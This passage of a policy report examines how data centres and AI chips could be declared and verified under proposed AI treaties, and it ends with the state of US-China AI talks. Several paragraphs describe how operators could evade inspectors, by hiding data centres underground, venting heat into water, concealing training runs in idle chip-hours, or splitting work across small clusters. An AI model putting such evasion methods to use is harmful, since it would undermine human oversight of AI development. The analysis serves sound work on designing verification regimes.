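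Outsiders can partly fill these gaps. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company announcements. In September 2026 it ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 MW. If a fifth of that goes to cooling and other overheads, about 757 MW is left for the computers, enough for about 378,000 chips at 2 kW each. The estimate falls to 303,000 if each chip needs 2.5 kW and rises to 505,000 if each needs 1.5 kW. Outsiders can therefore be sure that Colossus 2 is very large, but their estimate of its chips could be wrong by more than the total number on Ruritania's campus.

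### What the proposals would require

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute contains the most detailed declaration. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely. States would declare every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

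A cluster also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Nvidia's newer H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a cluster of ten H200s has 1,410 gigabytes and would have to be declared.

| | Nuclear site under the Additional Protocol | AI chip cluster under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | Within 180 days | Within 120 days |
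| Updates | Yearly | At least every 90 days |
| Main contents | A description of each building and a map | Location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips |
| Moving equipment | No advance notice for a move within the country | 14 days' notice and approval in advance |
| Broken equipment | No separate rule | Counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction |
| Checking | Selective visits | Continuous monitoring on site |

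The treaty's register is therefore closer to the uranium accounts, or to the 2015 inventory of Iran's rotor tubes, than to a list of buildings. The states would also have to gather scattered chips into fewer places. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, which is how most cloud customers already work.

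*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a more gradual route. National governments would first require usage reports from the largest data centres, and auditors would later visit to check that the reports matched the chips. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor the national systems. Only countries that complied could import advanced chips, giving countries a strong reason to take part as long as they could not make their own. However, Belfield's first step built on reporting rules that the United States abandoned four months after he wrote.

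Wasil and colleagues focus on how a government could catch someone who does not declare a data centre. They group ten methods by how much cooperation each requires. A country can use satellites, customs records and informants without the other side's consent, but it needs permission to carry out inspections and manufacturers' help to build reporting devices into chips. They also describe how an operator might hide a data centre by putting it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or building it inside a power station so that nobody outside notices the electricity it uses. Each of these raises costs, and a large project would probably need several at once.

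### What a building description leaves out

A hot cell or an enrichment hall has a limited range of uses, so the IAEA can infer from its description roughly what could happen there. A data centre's description is less informative, because its operator can use the same AI chips to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, with no change to the building.

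The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. According to the proposal, 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit. This is about 280,000 hours of work for a single chip, so a site with 50,000 H100-equivalents could reach the limit in 5.6 hours if the work divided perfectly among them. A yearly or even quarterly description of the site could not reveal a change that lasts only a few hours.

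One reply is to declare the work as well as the building. Under the draft treaty, operators would report the jobs their chips had run, and the agency would rerun some of them to see whether the results matched. This would expose a false description of a job, but not a job left out of the records. To find an omitted job, inspectors would have to compare the chip-hours reported with the chip-hours available. Over 90 days, 50,000 chips have 108 million chip-hours available, and a forbidden run would need only about 0.26 per cent of them. Idle time and repairs would usually account for far more than that, so the run could be hidden among them, much as six tonnes of uranium can go unnoticed in the output of a large mine.

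Auditors could also check an operator's logs against power readings. A busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one, so the readings would reveal if thousands of chips logged as idle had been running. Belfield also describes a proposal to send a computing problem to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve the problem in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which protects trade secrets. But a chip that is busy with permitted work might not solve it in time either, so the test seems most useful for chips that the operator has declared idle.

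It is harder to tell forbidden training from permitted use when the operator admits that the chips are busy. Training usually requires much more communication between chips than answering users does, so the draft treaty would let the agency limit the speed of the connections between them. However, developers now do a growing share of training by having a model generate many answers and rewarding the good ones, and generating those answers looks much like serving customers. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could probably detect forbidden training only if manufacturers built activity logs into the chips.

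Counting the chips is easier. A site with 50,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 695 racks. Suppose the operator has moved the chips out of 35 of them, or 5 per cent, and left dummies behind. An inspector who tested 60 racks at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding a dummy. This check shows that the chips are where the operator declared them, so they cannot be running in a secret data centre. That is arguably the most useful thing a site declaration could establish.

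Small undeclared clusters are still a problem. According to the paper proposing the draft treaty, sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find, those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy, those with 1,000 are uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 are likely to be quite difficult. A hundred hidden sets of 16 chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. Together they would reach the 10^24 limit in just over a week if they worked as efficiently as chips in one building, or in about ten weeks if slow connections made them ten times slower, as they might. The treaty forbids linking chips in this way, but each set would be just two servers in an office that looks ordinary from outside.

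The threshold would also have to keep falling. The authors cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, fewer than two H100s could do what 16 do now, and the agency would need to look for individual servers. The authors therefore want to restrict AI research too, which would be far more intrusive than declaring buildings.

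### Security and trade secrets

Like a nuclear site declaration, a detailed list of data centres would help a saboteur, or an enemy choosing targets to bomb. The draft treaty makes this worry more acute, because one of its stated advantages is that states could more easily disable chips that are all in known places. A government that expected to keep its promises might accept that, but would not if it feared an attack during an unrelated conflict.

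Supporters can answer that rival intelligence services probably already know where the largest data centres are. They probably know less about what is inside, so the agency could keep floor plans and details of power connections at the site for inspectors to read. Military data centres are a harder case. The EU exempts those that serve only defence, and the American nuclear protocol has a national security exclusion. An AI agreement with similar exemptions would leave out the data centres that rivals worry about most. The draft treaty would instead monitor sensitive sites with more instruments and fewer foreign inspectors.

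Companies would worry about revealing their plans and finances. The number and type of a firm's chips can reveal how large a model it plans to train, and a tenant's chip count can reveal how its business is doing. Declaring approximate figures and keeping them strictly confidential would deal with much of this. Companies would be harder to reassure about the treaty's rules for medium-sized training runs, those of more than 10^22 operations. Before each run, they would have to show the agency all their training code and data, which are among their most valuable secrets. Inspectors could remember what they had read, although they could not take copies away.

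A declaration limited to buildings, power and chips would avoid most of these disputes. Other governments could not use it to confirm that anyone was keeping to a limit on training, but they would learn how much computing power a country had and roughly where it was.

### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

Any such agreement would need the United States and China, which have only begun to talk about AI. Their first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls.

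The US and Chinese presidents agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Their officials held a first round in September during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next meeting would take place by November.

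The agenda so far is modest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump said they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

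Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this, and TechRadar adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which makes an inspection agency unlikely for now.

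The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it did. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, urged the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

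Neither government has publicly proposed declaring data centres. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would limit the dialogue to exchanging technical practice and avoid anything like an arms-control negotiation. More than that is probably unrealistic at present. The draft treaty's drafters also expect to start small, with voluntary openness before any limits. The two countries could begin by exchanging the names, locations and approximate power of their ten largest civilian data centres. Each can probably see most of the other's from space, so the lists would reveal little. Officials would also learn whether they could agree on where a site ends.
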